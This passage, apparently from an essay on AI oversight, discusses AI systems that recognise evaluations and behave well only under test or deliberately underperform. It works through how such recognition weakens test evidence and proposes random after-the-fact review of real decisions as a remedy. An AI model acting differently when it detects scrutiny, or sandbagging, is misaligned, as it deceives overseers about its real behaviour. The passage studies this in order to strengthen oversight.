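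Tests are also informative only if the system behaves in them as it does at work. AI developers now check whether it does, and Google's report has a section on models that recognise evaluations or deliberately underperform in them. If a system recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests would be evidence of how it behaves at work, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If it recognised every test, none would be. Overseers would not know how many it had recognised. The CIA considered a similar change of behaviour under scrutiny in 1965, when it discussed suspending its mail opening during a Senate inquiry.

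One way around this is for reviewers to examine a random sample of the system's real decisions, chosen after it has made them. The system cannot behave differently for the test, because nobody has yet selected which decisions to review. Direct access to its records would make this sampling easy. But the reviewers would still have to recognise a bad decision, and if the system is more capable than they are, they might need another system's help.
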